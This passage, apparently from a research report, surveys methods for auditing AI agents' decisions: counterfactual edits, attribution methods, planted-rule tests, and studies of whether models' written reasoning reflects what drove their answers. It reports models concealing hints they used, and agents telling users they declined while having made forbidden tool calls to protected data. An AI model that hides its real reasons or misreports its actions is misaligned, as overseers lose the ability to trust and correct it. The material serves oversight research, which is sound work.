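Bao and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers write down the expected change in advance. For the patient with the pulmonary embolism, they might write that if the chest CT is normal, the agent should either order another test for embolism or not code it. They might add that a harmless cyst on the abdominal scan should change nothing. Each statement can turn out false, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the result.

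This design also tests whether the agent responds correctly. In an ordinary removal test, any new diagnosis, even an absurd one, counts as a sign that the CT report mattered. If the researchers have written down the right response, an absurd diagnosis counts as a failure. This requires someone to know the right response, so where no guideline names the decisive findings, Bao and colleagues fall back on removing results to see what the agent relied on.

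Their runs with normal results come close to this design. They had a list of confirming tests for each disease and expected normal results to lower confidence, but they did not state which diagnosis or further tests should follow for each patient.

For the proposal, they cite *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026), which predicted 221 diagnoses from chest CT scans and looked for the written observation that best matched each predictor. A phrase about calcium in the arteries was the best match for 20 diagnoses, including urinary tract infection and major depression. For 86 diagnoses, the researchers then restricted the predictors to observations that clinicians considered relevant and retrained them. The ranking score was 0.751, compared with 0.741 before. This differs from the proposal because the researchers fixed the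 permitted evidence in advance and did not change a finding in a patient's scan. They state that the study does not show that a misleading signal was used or removed in any individual patient.

Zhuang and colleagues apply the full design to single decisions. Their benchmark, DecisionPivot, consists mostly of pairs of cases that differ in one detail, and a program computes the correct answer to each. In one example, a policy requires human review of requests to export data under a legal hold, unless the export has fewer than 100 records. A request for eight records should go through without review, but an otherwise identical request for 150 should go to the reviewer.

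A model scores only if it gets both cases in a pair right, so it fails if it overlooks the detail and gives the same answer twice. Jev got 31.0% of pairs right, while the largest StartLux model got 75.4%, or 86.9% in a version that writes out its reasoning when it is unsure. Jev may have noticed the detail in some of the pairs it failed, since many of the tasks require counting or arithmetic that it could have got wrong in both cases. It got 62% of pairs right when a clause in a document changed and 15% when the task was to count entries in a log.

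Other studies use parts of the design in medicine. Liao and colleagues assigned each finding an expected role, such as supporting a diagnosis or counting against it, but they used these roles to guide interpretation and left the final judgment to the reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets a target answer, then asks a language model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that should lead to that answer, and to answer the edited question. In one example, the model changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg in a question about a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, and reached the target. In another, it changed the patient from a man to a woman and its answer stayed the same. Because the model writes the edit, this tests whether it can predict its own answers, which is useful but a weaker test than one based on a doctor's prediction.

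All of these experiments concern single decisions. To study an agent this way, the researchers would also have to specify which tests it should order after the altered result, then let it run from that point. This would take little computing with Decision2Care, so the main demand would be on the time of clinicians, who would have to agree on the right response for each patient.

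## Dividing the credit for one decision among pieces of evidence

Several pieces of evidence in a file often support the same decision, and a reviewer may want to know how much each contributed. Attribution methods give each piece a score. The standard methods do this by re-scoring the decision on altered versions of the file. They differ in which versions they try and how they combine the results.

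### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose again that a patient's CT and ultrasound reports both describe an inflamed gallbladder, but that removing either one now makes some difference. A reviewer re-scores the file with and without each report and gets these invented probabilities of cholecystitis:

| Reports in the file | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Ultrasound only | 0.80 |
| CT only | 0.90 |
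| Both | 0.95 |

Below, *v*(*S*) is the probability of the model's original answer when the file contains only the set of pieces *S*.

Leave-one-out removes one piece from the full file and records the fall in probability:

score of *i* = *v*(all pieces) − *v*(all pieces except *i*)

The CT report scores 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and the ultrasound scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. These scores add up to 0.20, although the two reports together raised the probability by 0.65. The method credits neither report with the other 0.45, which comes from what they share. Bao and colleagues used this method when they removed one source at a time from Decision2Care's files.

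LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple sum to the model's answers on many altered files. It chooses a constant *b*₀ and a score *bᵢ* for each piece to minimize

Σ π(*S*) × [*v*(*S*) − *b*₀ − (sum of *bᵢ* over the pieces in *S*)]²

where the weight π(*S*) is larger for files that resemble the original. If the full file has a weight of 1, a file with one report missing 0.5 and the file with neither 0.1, the best fit gives the CT report 0.24 and the ultrasound 0.14. With equal weights it gives 0.375 and 0.275. The user has to pick the weights, and nothing about the decision shows which are right. LIME also assumes that the model behaves roughly like a sum for files close to the original.

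Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The reviewer imagines adding the pieces to an empty file one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each piece makes when it arrives. For *M* pieces, the formula is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that lacks piece *i*, and |*S*| is the number of pieces in it. The CT report adds 0.60 if it arrives first and 0.15 if it arrives second, which averages 0.375. The ultrasound adds 0.50 or 0.05, which averages 0.275. These scores add up to 0.65, the whole rise, as Shapley values always do.

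This guarantee depends on the model's answers to very incomplete files, including an empty one, and such files may be unlike anything it normally receives. The exact calculation also requires 2^*M* versions of the file, which is 64 for the six sources in a Decision2Care file (the history and the results of five tools) but more than a million for a document of 20 sentences. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, runs the model on a sample of the versions and fits a sum as LIME does, with weights that make the scores approximate Shapley values.

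Shapley values also hide how pieces work together. If either report alone would have raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.95, each gets 0.325. If neither has any effect without the other, each still gets 0.325. An interaction score separates the two cases:

*v*(both) − *v*(CT only) − *v*(ultrasound only) + *v*(neither)

This is −0.65 when either report is enough and +0.65 when the model needs both.

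### Near-certain probabilities

A decision model's top probability is often above 0.95, and this distorts all three methods. Delaunay gives the example of two redundant cues that support the same answer. Removing one lowers the probability from 0.989 to 0.943, which looks small. But the odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, and the combined probability of all other answers grows fivefold. In log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the drop is from 4.5 to 2.8. The same drop in log-odds would take a less certain model from 0.70 to 0.30.

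Delaunay therefore tested KernelSHAP with a standard software option that divides up the log-odds instead of the probability. This requires precise records but no extra calls. A log that rounds to two decimals stores any probability from 0.985 to 0.995 as 0.99, even though the log-odds over that range run from 4.2 to 5.3.

Log-odds are the better scale for measuring how much a cue contributed to the model's certainty. They can mislead a reviewer who wants to explain the action, because a controller with a threshold of 0.50 would have acted the same way at a probability of 0.943 as at 0.989.

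### Which words drove the answer

Delaunay's audit also tests whether attribution methods find the words that drive a model's answers. This part covers six open decision models, including Laya, Nimble-9B and two sizes of Tev1. It uses 100 texts, of which 60 ask whether one sentence follows from another and 40 are artificial emergency notes. Delaunay scored every word with each method, then deleted the top-ranked words and measured how far the probability fell. A larger fall suggests a more faithful ranking.

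For the smallest Tev1 model on the sentence task, deleting the words that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.59 on average. The average drop was 0.66 with the rankings from LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP, and 0.20 when words were deleted in random order. Across the six models, both versions of KernelSHAP clearly did better than leave-one-out.

Using log-odds instead of probabilities did not consistently improve results on these texts. Each version of KernelSHAP did slightly better than the other when Delaunay measured the fall on that version's own scale, but neither difference was statistically significant. On yes/no questions about the sentences, the smallest Tev1 model did worse with log-odds (0.50) than with probabilities (0.56).

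On those yes/no questions, even the best-fitting sum of word scores accounted for a median of only 3% of the variation in the models' probabilities and 33% of the variation in their log-odds. Most of the variation must have come from how words combine, which a separate score for each word cannot capture.

One emergency note describes a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, which are signs of a stroke. It also says that he wears reading glasses and arrived by ambulance at a relative's insistence. Tev1-4B gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Because the signs of stroke are redundant, deleting any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out ranked "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" among the top five words, while KernelSHAP on log-odds ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first.

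A doctor's preference for the second list wouldn't show that it is more faithful. Nobody knows which words Tev1-4B relied on, and it may have given real weight to the ambulance, which KernelSHAP ranked second on probabilities and fourth on log-odds. Delaunay's averages show why agreement with people is a poor test. With the smallest Tev1 model, leave-one-out agreed best of the four methods with the words people had highlighted and with the clinical signs planted in the notes, but it did worst when Delaunay deleted the words each method had ranked highest.

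### Planted rules with known answers

Delaunay planted rules in the questions to create cases where the right explanation is known. In a typical case, the note describes a minor sunburn and contains the word "saffron", and the question says that any note with the code word "saffron" counts as immediate, whatever the symptoms. Without the rule, the models gave such notes less than a 2% probability of needing immediate care, so a model that answers "immediate" when the rule is present does so because of the code word. The 300 cases include rules with one code word, rules that any one of two or three words can satisfy, rules that require two words together, and notes with a decoy that resembles the code word.

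An explanation can only recover a rule that the model followed. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85% to 96% of cases, but Laya followed them in at most 7%. Delaunay explained only the decisions in which the model had followed the rule, about 80 for each kind of rule.

Every method found the code word at least 95% of the time when the rule had only one, but the results differed when it had more. The middle columns of this table give the share of top-ranked words that were real code words. The last two columns give the share of decisions where interaction scores identified both the right words and the right relation between them.

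| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, either scale | Relation found from probabilities | Relation found from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 64% | 74% | 97–99% | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 66% | 49% | 97–99% | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both words needed | 96–97% | 96–97% | 96–97% | 100% | 91.1% |

Leave-one-out fails on either-or rules, as it did with the two reports, because when one code word is removed, the other keeps the probability high. KernelSHAP identifies the code words using either probabilities or log-odds, but the relation between the words is easier to recover from log-odds, which spread out probabilities close to 1.

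Log-odds do worse when the model needs both words. If the note contains only one of them, the probability is close to zero, where log-odds exaggerate meaningless differences. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.001 is 2.3 in log-odds, more than the effect of removing a cue in Delaunay's first example.

A reviewer doesn't know in advance which kind of rule applies. Delaunay suggests computing the interaction score from four versions of the text, which keep both leading words, only the first, only the second, or neither, and remove everything else. The score's sign was right in 98% to 100% of cases. But Delaunay gave the test the true pair of code words, so in practice its success also depends on finding that pair.

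Knowing how words interact can help predict what the model will do next. Delaunay had four other models predict the smallest Tev1 model's answers to 55 notes, without showing them the rule. Ten of the notes contained only one of two required words. Given a list of word scores, the largest of the four predicted none of those ten correctly. Given the signs of the interactions as well, it predicted all ten correctly, and its overall accuracy rose from 80% to 98%. A second model improved almost as much, but the other two barely improved.

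Code words such as "saffron" are much cruder than the evidence in a real file. A method that cannot find them is unlikely to find a subtle influence, but finding them is weak evidence that the method can find subtle influences too.

### Relevant passages and influential passages

For a long document, even one call per sentence can be too slow. Cheng and colleagues designed Jevidence to avoid the extra calls. When a language model processes text, each position takes in information from earlier positions in varying amounts, called attention weights. A large model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Jevidence records the attention weights from the last positions of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, to each sentence or table row. It scores the sentence or row by multiplying each head's attention by a fixed number and adding the results.

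Cheng and colleagues trained the fixed numbers by running leave-one-out on 44,747 questions and choosing the numbers that made the scores correlate best with the falls in probability. Once trained, Jevidence adds only 2% to 7% to the time a decision takes, while leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long. Jevidence needs access to the model's attention, so it cannot run on Jev.

They tested it on 3,279 questions about documents such as contracts, clinical trials and financial reports, in which people had marked the supporting passages. With one open decision model, Jeff-1.1-Large, Jevidence ranked a marked passage first for 90.3% of the questions, compared with 78.4% for leave-one-out and 62.6% for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's low score is weak evidence about Shapley values, because it was limited to 32 altered versions of each document, and the documents had about 37 passages.

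Jevidence surprisingly beat leave-one-out, the method that supplied its training data. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by the effect of deleting marked passages. The two methods were nearly equal (1.2 points apart on Jeff-1.1-Large) on questions where deleting one marked passage lowered the probability by at least 0.05. Jevidence led by 20 to 30 points on the remaining questions, where the evidence was redundant or the model could answer without the document.

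Leave-one-out makes a mistake when evidence is redundant. But when the model didn't need the document, a marked passage had little or no influence on the answer, so its low leave-one-out score is correct. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it measures how well a method finds passages relevant to the question, which is what Cheng and colleagues designed Jevidence to do. Their results are good evidence that Jevidence finds relevant passages, but they don't show that those passages produced the decision.

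Jevidence ranked a marked passage first for 77.6% of the 352 questions that a smaller model, Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B, answered incorrectly, compared with 90.2% of those it answered correctly. When the model was wrong, the marked passage supported an answer it did not give, so the ranking does not explain the error. The model may have misread that passage or followed a different one. To find out, a reviewer would have to delete each candidate passage and see whether the wrong answer changes.

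Another of their experiments has a similar ambiguity. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was right. The proposed answer was the correct figure, a wrong figure or just the letter "x". Jevidence's ranking barely changed, while leave-one-out found the marked passage much less often when the proposed answer was wrong or "x". Cheng and colleagues count Jevidence's stability as robustness, which is fair if the goal is to find relevant passages. But a model can reject "x" without reading the report. The passage probably didn't influence the answer in that case, so a measure of influence should change.

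Perplexity released a similar function, Locate, in November 2026 with a new version of its Decider model. According to Cheng and colleagues, Perplexity trained Locate on passages with known correct answers, and Locate runs separately from the decision, with additional weights and its own instruction about what to find. On the larger Decider model, Locate ranked a marked passage first for 90.9% of the questions, compared with 91.3% for Jevidence. Locate is further than Jevidence from explaining a decision, because Jevidence at least uses signals from the computation that produced the answer. If a hospital displays Locate's passages beside an agent's decisions, it should label them as relevant passages, not as reasons.

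### From one decision to a whole run

An agent makes many decisions in a run, and a reviewer usually wants to explain the run's overall outcome. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared attribution with explanations based on the log, or trace. For a simple classifier of job advertisements, attribution ranked words fairly consistently when the researchers altered the text slightly (rank correlation 0.86). They then studied text-writing agents, including one that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks with booking tools.

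For the trace-based explanation, a language model read the log of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or tracking the state of a booking inconsistently. It flagged inconsistent tracking in 53% of the failed airline runs and 19% of the successful ones. For the attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from the six flags and computed Shapley values for its predictions. Failure to follow the customer's intent ranked first and inconsistent tracking second. They conclude that attribution can summarize what tends to accompany failure across many runs, but cannot locate the fault in a particular run.

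The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The Shapley values explain the small model's predictions about runs, not the agent's choices, so they could not have located a fault. A fairer comparison would apply attribution to the agent's own choice at each step. The judge's flags also show only an association with outcomes. The judge flagged incorrect tool use in 45% of successful runs and 32% of failed ones, so a fault visible in the log is not necessarily why a run failed. The number of runs is also small, and the percentages imply 31 successful runs, while the paper's summary reports 28.

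Credit scores for single decisions do not add up to an explanation of a run, because the scores for each decision divide a different probability. In the invented pancreatitis case, a high lipase result led the agent to order a CT scan, and the scan settled the diagnosis. Shapley values for the diagnosis might give the CT report 0.60 and the lipase result 0.05. In the earlier choice of test, the lipase result might have raised the probability of ordering the CT by 0.50. The 0.05 is a change in the probability of a disease and the 0.50 is a change in the probability of an action, so their sum has no meaning. Connecting them requires knowing which test the agent would have ordered without the lipase result and what that test would have found. Scores computed from the original file do not contain that information.

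Shapley values can cover a whole run if the reviewer re-runs the agent for every combination of sources instead of re-scoring a finished file. Decision2Care's six sources give 64 combinations, so five runs of each, at the agent's median of 2.2 seconds, would take about 12 minutes per patient. The scores would divide credit for the final outcome among the sources, including credit for their effects on later tests. The reviewer would still need the log to see how each effect arose, for example that the lipase mattered because it led to the scan.

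### Choosing a method and testing it

| What the reviewer wants to know | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Would the action have changed without this one piece? | Leave-one-out, comparing actions as well as probabilities | One call per piece, plus one |
| How much did each piece contribute, if some repeat others? | Shapley values for whole reports or sentences | 2^*M* calls, or a sample of them |
| Is either of two pieces enough, or did the model need both? | The interaction score | Four calls |
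| Which passage should a person read to check the answer? | Jevidence or Locate | At most one extra pass |
| Why did the run end as it did? | Re-running, together with the log | At least one run per change |

LIME is missing from the table because it did about as well as KernelSHAP on ordinary text and much worse on either-or rules. Large pieces, such as whole reports, keep the number of calls low and often make the exact calculation possible. When the reviewer has to sample, she should repeat the calculation with a new sample. Even with 512 versions per text, Delaunay's log-odds rankings correlated at only 0.86 with those from 1,024 versions.

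Before relying on any of these methods, an organization can test it on its own model with planted rules. The online shop could copy 50 old complaints that its agent had accepted, add the word "cobalt" to each, and add a sentence to the question saying that the policy never covers a complaint containing that word. After discarding the cases where the model ignores the rule, it would check how often the method ranks "cobalt" first. It should repeat the test with an either-or rule and a rule that requires two words, because a single code word barely distinguishes the methods. The shop should use these rules only in test copies, because anyone who learned the code word could control the agent in the live system.

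A planted rule could also test whether Jevidence tracks influence. The rule would make the answer depend on a sentence irrelevant to the damage, such as one about the parcel's color, and the shop would leave the description of the ripped strap in place. If the model follows the rule, the sentence about color decides the answer, and a method that measures influence should rank it above the description of the strap.

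## Testing the reasons an agent writes down

Attribution methods infer from the outside what influenced a decision. An agent that writes text also gives its own reason, such as a sentence about faulty stitching before it refunds the backpack. Many researchers accept such text as accurate. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used models' written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

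Doubts about whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers go back to 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues that shifted models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answers often stayed the same. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, spread in late 2024. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that these models also leave out hints they have used. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they mentioned under 20% of the hints they used.

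### A reason for every command

One experimental tool requires coding agents to give a written reason for every command they run through a shell, a program that executes text commands. The agent must also label each command as one of seven types, such as collecting information, changing something, testing a hypothesis or undoing an earlier change. The tool does not run a command if the type is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters. For a hypothesis test, the agent must also state the belief being tested and what would refute it. The tool logs every accepted call with its reason and result.

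A program can check some of these entries without any experiment. If the agent labels a command as collecting information and the command deletes a file, the label is wrong. A reviewer can also find mistaken beliefs by reading the log, and in one run could have caught one before the final check failed. The agent wrote that its output should count four distinct customers, but the instructions asked for customers across all orders, and there were seven.

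A sensible reason beside a command doesn't show that the reason led to the command. In the tool's published examples, the reason comes last in each call. Language models write from left to right, so if the model produces the fields in that order, it finishes the command before it writes the reason. In that case, the written reason may still describe what produced the command, but it cannot have influenced the command. Putting the reason first would at least make influence possible.

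### Planting a cue

The manager can test whether the shop's agent leaves things out of its reasons by planting information in the files and checking whether the agent mentions it. She copies 50 old complaints and has the agent decide each one several times. She then adds a note to each copy, for example that a colleague would reject the claim, and runs them all again. If a decision switches to rejection more often than it does between identical runs, the note made the difference. If the agent's reasons for those rejections mention only the stitching, they omit the deciding factor.

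In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) adapted this test to agents. They gave 15 open models 5,000 prompts with a cue about the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The same cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference directly, while others left the model to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history. When an answer took the preferred side, the researchers checked whether the model had written that it was tailoring its answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

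All 15 models wrote this less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Agents get most of their evidence from tools, so tests that put cues only in the user's message probably make agents' reasons look more complete than they are. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

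Some of the reasons that omit the cue may still be faithful, since a faithful reason would not mention a cue that had no effect. Answers took the side the cue favored in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Every scenario came with a cue for each side, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match about half of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but some of the matches may still be coincidences.

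The test also needs models that follow the planted hint. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to examine. The post argues that the test remains useful, and newer results support it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on science questions that each model could usually answer. They put a wrong answer in a tag beside each question, and every model gave that answer more often than it did without the tag. Models followed the hint without mentioning it at rates 3 to 38 points above the no-hint rate.

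A cue test covers only the one influence that the researcher planted, so passing it is weak evidence about the rest of a reason. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from unplanned behavior instead. Its system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and a second model picks out something odd and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it. In one case, a line of code drew a random number from 2 to 11, but the model Gemma-3-27B described the range as 2 to 9. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

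A reviewer can also treat an agent's stated reason as a prediction. If the shop's agent paid because the stitching failed within a week, it should not pay when the customer reports cutting the strap with scissors. The manager can test this by changing the customer's report and running the agent again.

### Changing one step of the reasoning

The reasoning an agent writes before an action may have influenced that action. To test this, a researcher keeps the reasoning up to a chosen step, replaces that step with its opposite, and lets the agent continue from there. The researcher then compares the new answer with the original.

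Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, did this with an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The questions covered general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step, let the agent write the rest again and calculated

φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

where *a* is the original answer, *a*\* is the new one and *S* is their similarity from 0 to 1, as judged by another language model. A φ of 0 means that the answer did not change. The method counts a violation if the similarity is above a threshold even though the change to the step was substantial. The paper does not report the threshold.

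| Questions | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that knowledge stored in the model makes the decisions.

The paper's numbers are hard to rely on. It describes its sample as 500 questions in one place and as 30 reasoning traces in another, where the overall violation rate is 0.767, or 23 of 30. Rates that round to 92%, 96% and 20% require at least 12, 23 and 5 cases, or 40 in total, so they cannot all come from 30 traces. The paper also has no baseline for how much answers vary when the same question is repeated. Ordinary differences in wording may be enough to give a φ of 0.03, and may account for some of the 0.329 in mathematics.

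A more serious problem with the inference is that φ can be just as close to 0 when an agent used its reasoning as when it didn't. In one test, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still ended with nearly its original answer. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed such contradictions in later steps and returned to what it would have answered anyway. An agent that rejects an inserted error may still have relied on its own reasoning in the original run, just as an accountant who used her worksheet still gets the same total after correcting a wrong figure in it. The agent may also have had other steps that were enough to support the answer.

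*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* separates two questions that Project Ariadne treats as one. Deleting the reasoning tests whether the model depends on it, while inserting an error tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A model can depend on its reasoning and still not follow an inserted error, so the high violation rates do not establish that the original reasoning had no effect.

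A better version of the experiment would use both tests. The researcher would read what the agent wrote after the altered step and set aside the runs in which it corrected the error. She would also make the agent answer without reasoning. If it gave the same answers as often as before, she would have good evidence that it didn't need the reasoning.

### Replacing all of the reasoning

Small edits can also fail to reveal a real dependence. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied an agent that has to move log files into an archive without touching any locked file. Background events lock or unlock files during the task. The agent learns which file changed but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work out the file's state from the history.

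Mouseli and Moayedi built 114 pairs of histories for an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The two histories in a pair differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. When the agent acted on the reasoning it had written for each history, it never moved the locked file, and it moved the unlocked file in 45 pairs. Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the agent the history with the locked file and the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one. It moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs. So the action followed the reasoning even where the history contradicted it.

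Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the action in just one pair. A likely explanation is that the remaining text still contained a plan to leave the file where it was, and the agent followed it. Someone who had run only this test could have reached the less likely conclusion that the reasoning didn't affect the action.

The content of the reasoning also mattered in other tests. On 400 saved histories, Qwen3-8B tried to act on locked files in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots gave no such improvement. The results are strong for one kind of task, but they come from two small models by the same developer. The second model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved similarly in the main swap. In a harder version, where the file's lock had changed since the start, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file, and swapping its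 reasoning made little difference.

Earlier reasons can also affect an agent's later actions. In another experiment, a file was locked after an earlier note had correctly recorded it as unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when the agent's notes stayed in its history, and in 10 when Mouseli and Moayedi removed them. A logged reason may therefore have had no effect on the command recorded beside it but still have caused a mistake several steps later.

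### Asking the agent what it relied on

The reviewer can also ask the agent which information its answer depended on, then check the reply by removing information and seeing whether the answer changes. In the shop, the agent would end each decision with a line stating which it had relied on among the complaint, the order and the policy. The manager would rerun the decision several times with each one left out in turn, and compare the results with that line. The agent may have omitted something that affected the decision or listed something that did not.

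*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in eleven leading models. The models answered general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested an answer. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer but did so in at most one of four runs without the suggestion. It counted as non-influential if the model did not adopt it, or if the model also gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without it. The study excluded the cases in between.

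Nine of the models credited influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of those that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better, with 55% and 23%. Balanced accuracy, a common summary, is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it does not. A model that always credits the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scored 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, the best of the eleven models.

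Omitting a real influence is the more familiar error, but crediting a false one matters just as much in an audit. When an agent agrees with a doctor's suggested diagnosis, its agreement is a second opinion if it would have reached that diagnosis anyway, but adds nothing if it only repeated the suggestion. If the agent credits the doctor every time, an auditor can't tell these cases apart from its written reasons.

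Zhou and colleagues then trained open models to report more accurately what influenced their answers. They collected a model's own answers, removed suggestions to measure which ones each answer depended on, and rewrote only the closing line to match the measurement. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on new questions from 0.49 to 0.86. The share of influential suggestions it omitted fell from 100% to 14%, and after training it falsely credited 14% of the suggestions that had not influenced its answers. Three other models reached balanced accuracies of 0.85 to 0.90.

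Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not have this effect. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the closing line, which users see. The better method also had a side effect. The reasoning often contained a draft of the closing line, and after training the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of these responses, up from 2%. A log can therefore contain a more accurate statement alongside reasoning that contradicts it.

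The main difficulty for agents is covering the different kinds of input that can influence them. Qwen3-8B scored 0.72 on tool outputs before any training, 0.53 after training on user suggestions alone, and 0.84 after training that included tool outputs. Scores on notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, barely improved under any training. When the prompt contained two conflicting sources and the influential one was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models credited that answer only 8% to 9% of the time.

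Like other removal tests, the measurement can also miss redundant evidence. A model can learn to predict its dependence from outward signs, such as how obscure the question is. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim only that the attributions are accurate, not that the model has insight into its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behavior. The skill carried over to new prompts and to planted hints, whereas training models to write free-form explanations of their behavior gave mixed results. An agent's yes or no to "would you still have paid without the photograph?" may thus be more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of reasons, and it is much easier to check.

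### When the text and the tool call disagree

The simplest test compares what an agent writes with what it does, but it can find contradictions that aren't there. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and write out their reasoning before each move. When a program guessed the intended move from phrases in the reasoning, the actual move appeared to contradict it in 26% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models stated their decision on a separate line, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked out a move that the model had considered and rejected. The test is therefore more reliable on logs where the agent states its decision in a fixed field.

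Agreement between that field and the action doesn't show that the reasoning led to the decision. In one example, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and wrote down a rule under which, at the odds on offer, it should raise if that chance was above about 22%. It then decided to call because its hand was "marginal", and it did call, even though this contradicted its rule.

Messages to the user can be less reliable than a decision field. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) used mock data and tools to test six models in February 2026 on requests for protected data in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In some runs, the model told the user it could not help, although it had made the forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs, about 5%, even when the instructions told the model to check its authority before every call. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, 79%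 of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the message that followed the last tool call. An agent may have fetched the data, recognized that it was protected and then declined to pass it on. Its refusal would then be late rather than false, but the timing does not show whether this happened. Either way, someone who read only the message would wrongly believe that the agent never opened the records. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the message contained "[REDACTED]" where the tool call contained the real values. A reviewer can find such mismatches by comparing the message with a log of the tool calls, without running an experiment.

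### Agents that check their own reasoning

Some developers want the agent to audit its reasons before it acts on them. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a system built to do this. SAVER writes four candidate lines of reasoning in different styles, selects two, and checks their steps for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. It rewrites only the faulty steps and checks again, for up to ten rounds, before it commits to an answer.

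On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 9% of one small open model's reasoning steps were faulty with SAVER, compared with 27% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Yuan and colleagues describe this as more faithful reasoning, but by "faithful" they mean that the available evidence supports a step, whether or not the step influenced the answer. The same auditing procedure guided the repairs and scored the results, which favors SAVER over the methods it was compared with.

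The accuracy figures suggest that many of the repairs did not affect the answer. The full system got 43.7% of the HotpotQA answers exactly right, compared with 43.8% without the audit and 44.0% without the repairs, even though the unrepaired reasoning contained about four times as many faults. The repairs may have corrected some answers and made others wrong, so nearly equal accuracy doesn't prove they had no effect. Giving the model the unrepaired reasoning for the same questions, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with their swaps, would show how often the answer depended on the repaired steps.

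Such an audit is still useful in the shop, where it could stop a payment based on "the stitching was faulty" when the customer wrote only that the strap ripped. But the log should keep the original step as well as the repaired one, so that the reviewer can see the text that may have led to the decision.

### Tasks that the agent cannot do without writing

Most of the evidence so far counts against taking written reasons on trust. Emmons and colleagues made a good argument on the other side in 2025. When a task takes more computation than a model can do in a single pass, the model has to work through it in writing, where a reader can follow. The argument doesn't cover tasks that a single pass can handle, because the model can then answer without writing down its true reason.

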